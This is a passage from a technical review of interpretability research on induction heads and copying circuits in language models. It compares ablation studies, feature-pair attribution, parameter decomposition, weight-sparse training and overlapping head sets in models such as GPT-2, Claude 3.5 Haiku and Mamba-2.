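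Removing the plane is more selective in GPT-2 small and large, where it raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 and 1.3 nats. Wang also notes that in these models the loss on the first random block hardly moved, while the loss on the second rose almost to the level of the first. But the first block is a poor check on general damage. No model can predict random tokens, and the intact models already score worse on them than a uniform guess, so a model that could no longer predict English could do equally well. In GPT-2 small, head ablation was more selective than removing the plane. Ablating the whole community raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats and removed slightly more of the copying gain. In GPT-2 large, head ablation was less selective, and ablating the community of 184 heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.

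### A location or a bottleneck

A plane in the residual stream only carries information between heads and doesn't compute anything. Two coordinates are far too few to reliably identify the copied token among 50,000 possibilities, so its identity must travel mostly in other directions. The plane can at most carry something that the copying depends on. In GPT-2 this could be position, since a previous-token head has to work out which token is one place back.

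That makes the plane look more like a bottleneck than a place where induction happens, and the comparison planes support this reading. In GPT-2 medium, the chosen plane and the plane of greatest variation are nearly perpendicular, yet deleting either removes more than 80% of the gain. The same is true of the chosen and positional planes in Pythia 2.8B. If two almost unrelated planes are each necessary, neither can be *the* location of induction. Each may carry signals that many parts of the model use, or deleting it may push the stream into a state that later layers can't handle. Wang instead takes the differences between planes as a sign that the method finds directions the others miss.

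The second possibility is a concern because the deletion sets both coordinates to zero at every layer. Wang avoided this problem for heads by using mean values, and replacing the plane's coordinates with their means would be a fairer test. Swapping the coordinates between two texts would be a sharper one. If the plane encodes where to attend, the model should copy from the position that fits the other text, whereas a model that was only damaged would copy less.

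### Pairs of features

Features cut across heads in a more informative way, because several heads can read the same feature. The query-key attribution of Kamath and colleagues divides a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position, much as nuppal later did in GPT-2. It also works out which heads connect a feature s at one token to a feature t at a later one. Head h's share of that edge is

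a_s a_t (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) × (attention from t's token to s's token)

where the a's are the features' activations, the v's are their directions, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. The part of the edge that runs through attention is the sum of these shares over the layer's heads. Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer so that each edge spans only one and never runs through a chain of heads.

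For the second "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally text, they chose the heads with large shares, roughly 3 to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads. They removed the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally", but only from the input to these heads' queries and keys. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, because the intervention did not change their value vectors. This is good evidence that, on this text, a single feature largely determines where a sizeable group of heads attends.

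When Kamath and colleagues also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suggest that other heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. This amounts to a positive result on the freezing test for compensation, applied to induction on natural text, but they report it only briefly and without detailed measurements.

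Even here, induction uses more than one feature pair. When the text had "Aunt Mary Sue" and then "Aunt Mary", two kinds of match contributed independently to the attention on "Sue". "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Mary" matched the same feature on "Sue". A repeated line of code would need other pairs. So induction on one text can involve only a few feature pairs, even though the full list across all texts could be very long.

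### Parts of weight matrices

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training favours decompositions in which the model needs only a few parts to process any given text and the rest can be ablated. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads, so a single part can span several heads.

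Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this to a two-layer model with one head per layer. Each training sequence contained a special token twice, the second time at the end, and the model had to give the token that followed the first occurrence. The decomposition had 16 parts:

| Matrix | Parts in layer 1 | Parts in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 |
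| Key | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 11 |

The parts formed the expected two steps. First, the token after the special one attends back to it, and then the final token attends to the token after the special one. Ablating the parts judged unnecessary gave an output with a KL divergence of only about 0.0001 from the original. The first layer's attention pattern matched the original much less closely, so similar outputs don't mean that every step is the same.

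The compactness is largely due to the task. The repeated token was always the same special token, so the second head needed only one part to recognise it. The copied token could be any of 128, and carrying its identity took eleven parts. General induction has to match and copy any token, so it should need many parts for both steps. The model also had only one head per layer, so it couldn't be used to test whether a mechanism spread over several heads becomes compact when divided this way.

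A larger experiment did show this for the first step of induction. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One head in its second layer attended mostly to the previous token, but several others in that layer also attended substantially to it. A single query part and a single key part, each with weights in several heads, accounted for this. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query part made no distinguishable difference.

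So previous-token attention is compact in this unit, although it looks distributed across heads. It is not specific to induction, though. The query part was needed on 96.7% of tokens, and together with a different key part it also made heads attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks. One pair of parts directed several heads' attention to the previous token, but the heads seemed to read mostly different information there, so their outputs remained distributed. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace a complete induction circuit.

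They also found that a lenient ablation test can make circuits look too compact. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". When they looked for parts that could produce this prediction with all the others removed, the circuits they found were small but often outperformed the full model. They then required the prediction to survive partial ablations of the other parts, chosen to do as much harm as possible. The circuit grew to 150 parts, and the worst ablations still lowered the probability to 0.443. Any small induction circuit that has passed only one fixed ablation may look too compact for the same reason.

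*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) divides GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 442,368 parts, each tied to a feature of the residual stream, and examines the parts within a known induction head, 5.5. On the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this head attends from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". One query part, active on names, and one key part, active on tokens that follow names, contributed most to this attention. Removing the pair from the weights eliminated the induction pattern.

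The pair can't fully explain the match. "And" also follows a name in that sentence, so something else must favour "went" over "and". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no part for "token after John". On the output side, one part they identified behaved like an induction component on a separate test, but so did at least three others. They tested the query-key pair by its effect on one head's attention, so we don't know how much copying the model would lose without it.

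### Models trained to have few connections

A model can also be trained so that its circuits are small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else held at its mean activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

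The closest of these tasks to induction is tracking a variable's type. If the code contains "current = set()", the model must later follow "current" with ".add" and not "+=". One head copies the name "current" to the "set()" token. When "current" appears again, a second head matches it with that copy and retrieves the information that the variable is a set. This circuit uses four query or key channels and three value channels across the two heads (a channel is one of the numbers in a head's query, key or value). The Aunt Sally circuit has the same two steps.

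Gao and colleagues describe this circuit only in outline and report its ablation results pooled with those for the other tasks. The model also has to choose between only two answers, so it doesn't need to be able to copy an arbitrary token. The result shows that a trained transformer can do something close to induction with very few parts, but ordinary models may not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up on single weights, points to a real difference between sparse and ordinary models. It reports that many of the surviving weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, which is not the case in ordinary ones.

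Other design choices may also concentrate induction. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) finds all five detected induction heads in a single layer of a model that computes keys and values from one compressed vector. The evidence comes from attention patterns, without ablation, and the link to the compressed vector is a hypothesis.

### Two sets that both pass

Even if ablating a compact set of units eliminated induction and little else, a quite different set might pass the same test. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports this in Mamba-2, a model that carries a running state through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate in each head controls how strongly each token changes the state, and many gates open widest at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line.

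For this behaviour, Jiang and Zhang picked one set of heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of the text and another set with the highest activations. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 heads were in both. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, from ablating each set, minus the increase from ablating random sets of the same size.

| Heads ablated | First eight tokens of the text | New lines |
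|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without the shared 13 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without the shared 13 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Either set would have passed as the circuit if it had been the only one tested. For the first eight tokens, the heads in both sets explain most of the second set's effect, so the sets differ less than their membership suggests. New lines are the better example because each set still had a clear effect after Jiang and Zhang excluded the shared heads.

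The behaviour is not induction, and Jiang and Zhang did not find a comparable pattern of overlapping sets in four Pythia transformers. They suspect that Mamba-2 is prone to this pattern because all the channels in a head share one gate. Still, disjoint sets also pass in the induction experiments. In GPT-2 small, removing either the five strongest induction heads or the other 25 heads in their community eliminates more than 60% of the copying gain. The two groups may perform successive steps of one circuit, in which case both belong in it.

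Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting a second set by a different method, then ablating the members that the two sets don't share. For induction, one set could come from attention patterns and the other from effects on copying. Separating the previous-token heads from the induction heads beforehand would prevent two steps of one circuit from being mistaken for two separate circuits.
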